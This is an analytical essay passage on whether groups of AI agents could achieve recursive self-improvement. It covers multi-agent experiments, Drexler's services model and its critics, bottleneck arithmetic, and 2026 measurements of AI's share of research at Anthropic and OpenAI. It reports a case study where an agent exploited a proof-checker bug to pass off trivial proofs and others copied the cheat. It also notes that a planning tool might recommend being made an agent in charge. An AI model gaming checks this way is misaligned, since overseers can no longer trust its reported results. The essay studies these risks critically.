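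Organised groups have also produced new research results. In August 2026, Google reported that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The agents worked for hours or days, criticising and revising each other's work. One result was a proof of Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, which the proof-checking program Lean verified. Mathematics suits a group because a proof checker can pick out one correct attempt among many failures. But Google's announcement does not compare the teams with a single agent given the same model and computing power, so it doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed.

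### A society of two million agents

The Superminds Test examined a group that nobody had organised. MoltBook is a social network on which more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Li and colleagues added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers, to see what the others would do.

The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of them correctly on their own. On MoltBook, 0.19% of the questions received at least one comment with the right answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14%. These rates were so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

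The 35 questions that attracted comments allow a fairer comparison. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. Four questions received at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole was correct on three. Most comments offered praise or general remarks. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that contained explicit answers and gave the rest to nine models as background. Three models then did better and five did worse.

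Two easier tests helped identify the problem. In one, different comments supplied the facts needed to answer a simple arithmetic question. Of 103 posts, 93 received no reply from MoltBook's agents, but 11 of the 12 agents that tried to answer were correct. In the other, agents only had to read the latest number in a discussion and post the next one in the sequence. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the sequence correctly.

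These results clearly show that two million capable agents do not become collectively intelligent just by sharing a website. They show much less about what the agents could do together if they tried, because nobody had told them to solve problems or given them any reason to. A human social network might not do much better with exam questions from strangers. The arithmetic test suggests that many of the agents could combine information from several sources when they tried.

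### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task people routinely can, might first appear as a network of agents. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. No single agent would be able to perform every task, but the network would, because each task would go to a member with the right skills or tools.

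A network of specialised AI agents could develop general ability that none of its members has alone. AI systems are already better at some tasks than others, and the scaffolds that developers build for particular jobs make agents more specialised. The best general models are too expensive for most work, which gives businesses a reason to buy cheaper specialists. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make these specialists easier to combine. If connecting agents remains expensive, fewer of them will be connected and general ability will take longer to emerge.

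A patchwork AGI could develop gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning tasks. It might also develop without an orchestrator. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models how agents could settle into different roles on their own. In the model's basic game, two agents each choose to go ahead or hold back. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point. If both hold back, each gains 3. If only one goes ahead, it gains 6 and the other gains 2, for an average of 4. In the equilibrium where the agents choose independently and at random, they average only 2.5 each, so both benefit on average from having a way to tell whose turn it is to go ahead.

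In this model, agents act on what they observe of each other's past behaviour, and their actions reinforce the differences that others observe. Noise erases these differences unless the feedback is stronger than a threshold, in which case they grow into lasting roles. Depending on the mix of situations the agents meet, roles may appear one by one or many at once. The model shows how a division of labour could arise suddenly without a designer, but its agents only play simple games, and it doesn't show that they would acquire general intelligence.

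People might not notice a patchwork AGI at first, because developers usually test systems individually. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would count a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it hired people for narrow tasks but set its own objectives. The distinction is sensible, because any network that could ask people for unlimited help would pass a test of general ability.

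The economic argument is the weakest part of the hypothesis. It explains why cheap specialists would exist alongside a general model, but not why they would collectively achieve general ability before a single general model did. The specialists also have to cover every important skill between them, because one missing skill could stop a project however good the others were. Results from Kim and colleagues also suggest that combining models may add less as the individual models improve. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's agents are often only superficially specialised, since many groups consist of one general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain by working in parallel, not by combining different skills.

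Genewein and colleagues consider groups of AI systems as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement. If each agent already matched a person, members of a group would not need to fill gaps in each other's basic abilities. The group could operate like a very large organisation whose members think quickly and can work day and night.

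Such an organisation might also have less bureaucracy. Companies have layers of management partly because a chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive might come close to doing so. The agents could instead coordinate through markets, using prices to judge what work is worth doing. Genewein and colleagues leave open how performance would grow with the size of the group. Millions of fast human-level agents would probably achieve more than any existing company on work that is easy to divide, though they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

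### Evans, Holme and the lessons of human society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all from a Google research team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence is social by nature. They think the idea of a single mind raising itself to superintelligence is almost certainly wrong, and they expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents.

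Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from individual reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In a study that these researchers cite as their own, models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote something like a conversation between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this behaviour made the models more accurate. It also appears when developers reward a model only for getting the right answer.

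This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but not that groups do better than individuals. If one model can conduct the whole debate, it gets some of the benefits of a group without having to send messages. This supports Yudkowsky's point that AI may blur the distinction between groups and individuals.

Evans and colleagues also argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to know how the whole economy worked. AI agents could extend this pattern by copying themselves, dividing a problem among the copies and recombining the results. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to work as hard on institutions for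 agents as on the agents themselves. They think agents will need well-defined roles, like those of judge, lawyer and juror, which allow a court to work whoever fills them.

History shows that organisation can greatly increase what people achieve with the same brains. But one example used to support this view, that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not through better individual brains, points the other way. The research behind it found that species with larger groups also have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so better individual minds and larger groups seem to have developed together. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but no group of them has developed writing.

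The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He wrote that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, and that the two might now roughly cancel out. In that case, past collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that AI systems are trained on, but neither people nor societies of agents could get much further. He also warned against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people with a financial or professional interest in it.

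Holme offered this as a possibility, and his evidence is thin. He cites the falling returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well, but returns could be falling because ideas get harder to find. Science also continues to make discoveries, so its gains have not cancelled out yet.

Holme's better objection is to arguing from human society, which is a poor guide to groups of AI agents. Unlike people, agents can share memories and copy themselves exactly, but the copies may have less variety than a small human team. Holme admits that his own case for collective stupidity relies on the same kind of analogy, and he would rather researchers stopped using it and studied what agents actually do. The experiments so far support him on this point, since groups of similar agents did much better than one agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning.

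## How a group of AI systems could produce a seed AI

A group of AI systems could lead to a seed AI in three ways. The group itself could be the seed AI, with its members improving each other. The group could design a seed AI that is a unitary system, meaning a single AI agent. Or systems from many developers could together become a seed AI without anyone planning it.

### Three possibilities

A group that is itself a seed AI might look like an AI company staffed by 1,000 agents. Some write training code, while others prepare data, design networks or test the results. Together they train a better foundation model, and the company switches all 1,000 agents to it. The agents are then better researchers in the next round, though none of them rewrote itself or understood the whole process. This would count as recursive improvement under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki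 and Sienicki, 2026), which allows the improving system to be an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

A group of AI systems could also improve without better models. Genewein and colleagues note that agents can produce tools, proofs and data that save others from repeating the work. Agents can also specialise, which frees resources for further specialists. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, whatever books he owned. An AI group might halve the resources it needs for debugging by giving the work to a specialist, then use what it saves to run an agent that plans experiments.

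A group that designs a unitary seed AI needs to succeed only once. Its members could each be too limited to improve AI design alone, yet together build a system that can. Later progress would depend on that system's abilities, and the group might no longer be needed.

A seed AI could emerge from ordinary trade without anyone planning it. One company might sell a coding agent, another a service that finds errors in training data, and a third a tool that makes chips run faster. If each used the others' products to improve its own, the whole network could improve. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could buy skills from each other in such markets. They compare the likely pace to the spread of electricity, when businesses spent heavily on reorganising before they saw large gains. An unplanned seed AI might therefore take a long time to form and then improve quickly.

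This is probably the least likely of the three to come first. Software companies already improve their products with each other's tools, but people decide which tools to adopt. AI companies also have good reasons to keep their best research methods secret. A network of competitors would therefore share only what its members were willing to sell, while a single company can give all its agents access to everything it knows.

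### Bostrom's argument from indirect reach

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that each of his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually create the other two. *Superintelligence 5*, another of the online reading group's summaries, distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes the tasks it can do by first building something else. The three forms differ in direct reach, but if each can build the others, they have the same indirect reach. For example, if a collective superintelligence could not solve a problem itself, it could build a quality superintelligence to solve it.

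The argument depends on whether a system can directly build the other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence could probably build a speed superintelligence. Making an AI faster means improving chips, software and the connections between processors. Engineers can divide this work among themselves and measure their progress by timing the system. A speed superintelligence could build a collective one even more easily, by copying itself.

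It is much less clear that a collective could build a quality superintelligence, because designing one could be among the problems that no number of lesser minds could solve.

There is some evidence that a group of AI systems could design a system more capable than the group itself, because designers don't need to have the abilities they are building. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Genewein and colleagues mention, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its designers didn't have to know how to play that well, because they only had to design a program that could learn to. But the rules of these games determine who wins, which gave AlphaZero a reliable signal to learn from. A group trying to build a system far more capable than itself would have no comparable signal for general intelligence, and might not recognise a better design when it had one.

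Another weakness is that "eventually" sets no time limit. A collective that took fifty years to build a quality superintelligence would have the same indirect reach as one that took five weeks, but human researchers might well build one before the slower collective did. We therefore can't infer much from equal indirect reach about which form would matter in practice.

Bostrom's argument also starts from a collective that already far exceeds every existing organisation. Improving AI takes much less ability than that, since ordinary AI companies already do it. A group of agents about as capable as one of these companies could start improving AI, though there would be less reason to expect it to reach every other form of superintelligence.

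The reading group's summary suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well, because it would not have to split up tasks or exchange messages. A collective might seem to have an advantage in the diversity of its members, but one fast system could try different approaches in turn. If this is right, a collective might improve itself by merging into fewer, faster agents, becoming more like a unitary system.

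### Drexler's distributed improvement

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes in detail how a collective of AI systems could automate AI research, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task for a client, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. A comprehensive set of services would cover any task that people want done, including developing new services.

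Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. He concludes that they will also gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. Because these tasks are only loosely connected, a system that designs chips doesn't need to know how to create a benchmark, and none of the work requires an AI that can do everything.

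For example, an architecture-search service might find a network that learns from less data. A training service could use it to build a better coding service, which might write faster programs for running experiments. The search service could then test more networks. The services build replacements for one another, and none modifies itself. Drexler calls this kind of improvement "systemic". In his view, such a system might produce general-purpose agents, but it can work without them.

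He also argues that putting all of this inside one agent would make it harder to build. The agent would still need every function the services perform, since "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". Developers would also have weaker versions of the technology before they could build a self-improving agent. They would naturally use these to speed up their ordinary research, so automated research would already be under way by the time anyone could build the agent.

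Separate services also have practical advantages. Each released version can stay fixed, so developers can test it thoroughly. Independent services can also review each other's proposals. Basic research could run with little human involvement, while people would give more guidance on products that affect the outside world.

The assumption that AI can automate every human task already contains most of the conclusion. Those tasks include deciding what an AI company should work on next year, which doesn't look much like a bounded service. Drexler expected in 2019 that fundamental innovations, and the choice of which kinds of design to search through, would depend on human insight "for some time to come". In the early stages of his model, the services therefore make human researchers more productive. The collective becomes self-sustaining, improving without human ideas or judgement, only as automation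 nears completion.

Drexler expected almost complete automation of AI research to follow naturally from progress in AI. Scott Alexander, a sympathetic reader, doubted this. In his *Book Review* of the report, he wrote that each service would solve certain research problems, but people would still have to combine the results and build something new. He thought that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. If Alexander was right, people would still be the ones improving AI, using the services as tools.

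### Whether a single agent would do better

Many readers of Alexander's review answered Drexler with an older essay, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern wrote it in reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like a map application, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to people. Gwern argues that AI systems able to act for themselves would outcompete such tools.

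Part of the argument is economic. As an AI gets faster, waiting for a person to approve its decisions takes up a larger share of the total time. If human approval takes half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to remove the person. Commercial practice has moved in this direction. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it.

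Gwern also argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An AI that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Skill at making these choices helps it design neural networks, including its own successor. An agent could still just answer questions when acting would not help, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

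This is a good argument against a collective in which people approve every step, or in which no system can choose its own experiments. It is much weaker against collectives in general, because they can consist of agents. Gwern's comparison of agents with tools does not show that one agent would do better than a thousand. Drexler's model also allows agents, as long as their tasks are bounded.

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), challenges the division into services more directly, arguing that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. His example is writing the reply itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. An AI could have many parts, but Ngo expects a system that learns how to divide its own work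 to outperform one whose divisions people had to specify or understand.

Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for different tasks. If services also need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them all. Foundation models have largely confirmed this, since one model can now write code, analyse data and translate. Drexler's report paid little attention to the possibility of a single model supporting so many services.

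In a debate about *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 LessWrong post, one participant argued that copies of GPT-4 were better described as one entity than as a society, because they shared the same memories and mostly the same values and had no internal factions. The post's author replied that each copy still provided only a bounded service, and that millions of copies could form a coalition without being a single agent. The author expected self-improvement to come from AI systems helping researchers, with people gradually becoming unnecessary.

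How the copies behave matters more than which description we choose. If they run on one model, improving that model upgrades every copy at once. But if the copy that designs a change makes a mistake, the copy that checks it may miss the mistake too. Another participant in the debate suggested having models from different developers check each other, which would reduce this problem but make upgrades less uniform.

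Even if a collective came first, Ngo expects that unified agents would eventually overtake it because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would pursue self-improvement harder. A collective might even recommend this change. *Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI asked for the best plan to achieve a goal would consider all the resources available to its user, and that one of the most useful is the AI itself. A planning service asked how to speed up AI research might therefore propose that its user turn it into an agent and put it in charge. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make self-improving agents easier to build, but claims there would be little reason to build them.

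Neither side has shown whether a group of agents or a single agent is better for AI research as a whole. Experiments with small groups of agents suggest that this depends on the task. AI research includes tasks that suit a group, such as testing a hundred separate ideas, and tasks that might suit one agent, such as working out why a training run failed after following it from the start.

### How bottlenecks limit a large group

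A group can make most of a project much faster without making the whole project much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go to thinking and programming and 10 to waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, it takes 0.9 days. The waiting still takes 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and the speedup is only about 9-fold. In general,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

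where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. This is Amdahl's law, which is also behind Gwern's trading example.

Waiting now takes up 92% of the project. Making the agents another ten times as fast would raise the speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the waiting time would raise it to 17. A capable group would therefore look for shorter experiments instead of trying to think faster. Whether it could find them depends partly on how much it could learn about large models from small experiments.

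Large groups also waste effort by duplicating work. If λ, the exponent for how progress rises with research effort, is 0.5, then 10,000 equal researchers progress 10,000^0.5 = 100 times as fast as one. Doubling that rate would take 40,000 researchers. A single researcher who worked 10,000 times as fast would not duplicate work, so they could progress 10,000 times as fast if nothing else held them up. A group could narrow this gap by sharing results quickly, so that no two agents tried the same thing. If this raised λ to 0.7, the 10,000 researchers would progress about 630 times as fast as one.

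The two limits can combine. Suppose 10,000 agents do the thinking 100 times as fast as one agent, but a tenth of the time one agent would take is waiting that can't be shortened. The whole project then goes only about 9 times as fast. This calculation would be too pessimistic if λ came from historical data, because past delays in experiments would already have lowered λ.

With a ninefold speedup, ten years of progress would still take only about 13 months, and a better model at the end could start the next round. The bottleneck limits how fast a group could improve AI, but its improvements could still help produce others.

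AI groups can also grow much faster than human ones. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law took about four decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could multiply its AI researchers by about as much within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If the effective supply of computing power, which includes gains in software, grows tenfold a year, the company could run this many researchers on a constant share of its computing power after about 15 months. But part of that growth comes from spending more on hardware. Without the extra spending, growth would be about 4.5-fold a year and the wait would be closer to two years.

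Genewein and colleagues conclude that research getting harder might be only a minor obstacle once AI can do the research. This seems reasonable for the thinking involved. But if the pace of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), 18 times as many researchers would speed it up only about fourfold, and they would still need chips and time for their experiments.

### Whether separate skills add up to AI design

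A group could be superhuman at programming, statistics and chip design and still be poor at designing AI. Improving an AI involves six kinds of work, from finding a weakness to choosing what to try next. Suppose a group does each of five kinds correctly 99% of the time but judges results correctly only 20% of the time. If a round succeeds only when all six are done correctly, 19% of rounds succeed. Perfecting the other five skills would increase this only to 20%, while judging results correctly 60% of the time would increase it to 57%.

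The group is very useful when people supply the missing judgement, but it can't continue without them. Three abilities seem most likely to be missing in this way.

Choosing problems is the easiest part of research to replace with effort. If one idea in 100 works and a group of AI systems can't tell which, it can test them all. At $1,000 per test, this costs $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. At $1 million per test, it costs $100 million, and a researcher with good enough taste to narrow the list to ten would save $90 million. Testing every idea can therefore make up for poor taste when experiments are cheap, but AI research often needs expensive ones.

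Judging results is harder to replace, because trying more things also creates more chances to be fooled. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the conjectures became difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

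The study shows that a group can spread a false success faster than a single agent could, and that some members may notice and object. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the problem if they had been able to penalise cheats or call in the experimenters. A group doing AI research would need a similar arrangement.

The third ability is integrating the parts. One service might save memory by cutting the training text into short passages, while another designs a network to work well with long documents. Each could do well in its own tests, but the finished model would never be trained on the long documents it was designed for. Twenty changes form 190 pairs that could conflict, and there are more than a million ways to choose which changes to include. Nobody could test every combination on a large model, so the group needs to understand which changes are likely to interact.

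Drexler answers that some services can specialise in coordinating others. Ngo replies that a coordinator able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, and might have to carry out long and complex plans. The group would then resemble one general agent with very good tools more than a society of specialists. Ngo recognises that Drexler could also divide the coordinator into smaller services. They would then disagree about whether the divided coordinator could keep up with a unified one.

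Ngo's objection seems right for the hardest decisions, such as whether to abandon an approach that has worked for years. It is less convincing for routine improvements, where a service could test combinations of changes and keep the best. Such improvements matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in AI software efficiency to many small changes that add up, and few to breakthroughs such as the transformer.

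A collective might also be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that even if current models have a similar limit, a large collective might still become superintelligent. That could work for problems that can be solved with existing concepts. For other problems, adding members would help only if the group could form concepts that no member could form alone.

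This limit may not matter much at first. AI has already solved hard research problems using concepts it learned from people. One was the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. A group of AI systems could probably make many improvements to AI before it needed an idea as new as calculus was in Newton's time.

### Comparison with human researchers

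Human researchers have collectively made AI much more capable without redesigning themselves. Chip engineers, mathematicians and programmers built today's systems together, and none of them understands every part in detail. This collective progress is weak self-improvement, and it supports Drexler's claim that AI can advance without a self-modifying agent.

The success of human science is good evidence that many researchers with general intelligence can together do what one can't. It is weaker evidence that a collective of narrow AI services could do the same, because every human researcher has general intelligence. A chip engineer, for example, can notice that a result looks wrong, explain the problem to a programmer and move to another field if a better opportunity appears.

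One reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion used four lists of important advances to calculate that the number of advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, so the extra scientists seemed to have added almost nothing. The reader blamed poor organisation, because scientists can absorb only a small part of what others publish, and thought that fixing this would have effects similar to a fast singularity.

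Others replied that the easy discoveries came first. One physicist said that the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but that a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several different sheets almost perfectly. The physicist doubted that science would progress as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. This is a strong reply. Lists of important advances also tend to include only the few most impressive achievements of each period, so they could miss much of what the extra scientists contributed.

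If organisation is part of the problem, a group of AI agents could have an advantage, because every agent could download an important result on the day another agent found it. An AI group could also replace its members with better ones, which human science cannot do because a new generation of scientists takes decades to train and has the same kind of brain as the last. If 1,000 AI agents train a model that is better at research, all 1,000 can run on it as soon as it is ready. Repeating this would turn the weak self-improvement of a research community into the strong kind.

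### Telling a self-sustaining collective from a productive one

A productive group of AI agents could look self-sustaining for a while. A company's researchers might have a list of 500 ideas for improving its model and be able to test 50 a year. If the agents could test 5,000 a year, they would finish the list in about five weeks. Progress would be 100 times as fast during those weeks, then stop unless someone supplied more ideas.

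Whether it stops depends on how many good new ideas the agents get from each test. Call this number m. The 500 original ideas lead to 500m more, those lead to 500m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total is

500 / (1 − m),

which is 1,000 ideas for m = 0.5 and 2,500 for m = 0.8. At 5,000 tests a year, even the longer list would last only six months. If m is 1 or more, the group never runs out. In practice m would change over time. It would probably fall as ideas got harder to find and rise if the agents became better researchers, so a self-sustaining group has to improve quickly enough to keep it from staying below 1.

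A direct test would be for people to stop contributing ideas and judgement and see whether improvement continues. They could still supply electricity and chips, maintain the computers and stop the process if it became dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that autonomous improvement may rely on human infrastructure, but they require a clear account of how much people contribute and when. Otherwise a company could call its research autonomous while its engineers rejected the bad proposals each morning, as Lenat did with Eurisko.

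The test would have to run for several generations of models, so that the group used up the ideas people had left it. The agents should not be able to alter the measures of progress. Researchers could also compare how good each generation is at improving AI systems with how good the previous one was, because a group might keep producing better products without producing better AI researchers.

This test would be much harder to run on an unplanned collective. Thousands of people at many companies would contribute small decisions, and nobody could ask them all to stop. Outsiders would have to estimate how often people still proposed, changed or rejected improvements, and how much those decisions mattered. Most of that information would be in the private records of competing companies, which have little reason to publish it.

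## How much of AI research AI systems do now

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Some measure the amount of work, such as lines of code or completed tasks, and others measure how quickly the companies' models improve. The figures show fairly clearly which parts of the work AI has taken over, but they don't show whether either company's AI could keep improving unaided, because neither company has tested whether progress would continue without human ideas and judgement.

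### Code

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers only production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. It may be too low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

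AI systems can write most of the code without doing most of the research. If a researcher spent 40% of the week on code and the rest choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, having AI do all the coding would let the researcher do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work. People also have more code to review than before, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck.

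The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity more than quality. Some of the extra code does work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

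### Tasks

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, introduced an index that rates each kind of work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 4, AI leads the work, meaning that it does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

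IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The two copies could easily share a tendency to overrate Claude's part in the work.

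The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also make progress look more abrupt than it was. If many kinds of work were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have brought them all to that level at about the same time. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts that extend the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, who concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it by the end of that year. The remaining tasks could also be much harder to automate than the ones Claude took over first.

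In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents therefore still failed to complete more than half of these tasks on their own, although they can sometimes complete tasks lasting several days.

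The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the 46% covers only the tasks that researchers delegated, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may avoid giving agents work that they expect to go wrong, which would raise the rate. They may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would lower it. The trend in the rate is therefore probably more informative than its level.

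A 46% success rate is very useful when a researcher can spot the failures, and much less useful otherwise. If a project required five such tasks in a row, and success on each were independent of the others, agents working alone would complete about 2% of projects (0.46⁵), or 31% if their success rate per task were 79%. A researcher who checked each step and redid the failures could finish every project and still save a lot of time.

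The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Research may still be going less than four times as fast, because the agents' days may go to less valuable work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than such measures do.

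### What researchers report

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 was the median answer of 130 people, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff put the average gain at about 12-fold for the most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff gave these answers by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls.

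Experiments would be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much faster software developers work with AI than without it. A growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers a lot, so leaving them out made the effect look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

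In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. In a review that May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. In an updated review, METR had no further objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence but kept its other criticisms.

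Recursive improvement could begin before an AI does every part of the research, so a company that waited until then to look for it could miss much of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then studied the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

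The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

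Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in April 2026, brought by Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. METR worked from records of these models and did not try them itself.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

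Human inventions can also accelerate progress. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speedup in three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. That speedup began before AI did much of the research. The jump in capabilities with Mythos Preview may also have been largely human work. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's release, notes that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human efforts but gave no details.

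METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the part of the assessment that matters most for recursive improvement. They also cannot check METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

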